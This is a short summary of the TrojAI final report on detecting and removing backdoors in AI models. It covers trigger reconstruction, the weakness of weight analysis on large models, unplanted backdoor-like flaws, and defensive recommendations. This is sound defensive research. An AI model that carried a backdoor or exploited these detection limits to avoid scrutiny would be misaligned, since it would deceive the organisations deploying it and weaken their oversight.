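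*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors and describes complete removal as an unsolved problem. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful way to detect backdoors, but it took a lot of computation, and methods that analyse the weights became much less effective on large models. Some models also had weaknesses that worked like backdoors although nobody had planted them. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations check where their models and data come from, filter inputs and outputs at run time, and keep monitoring models after deployment.
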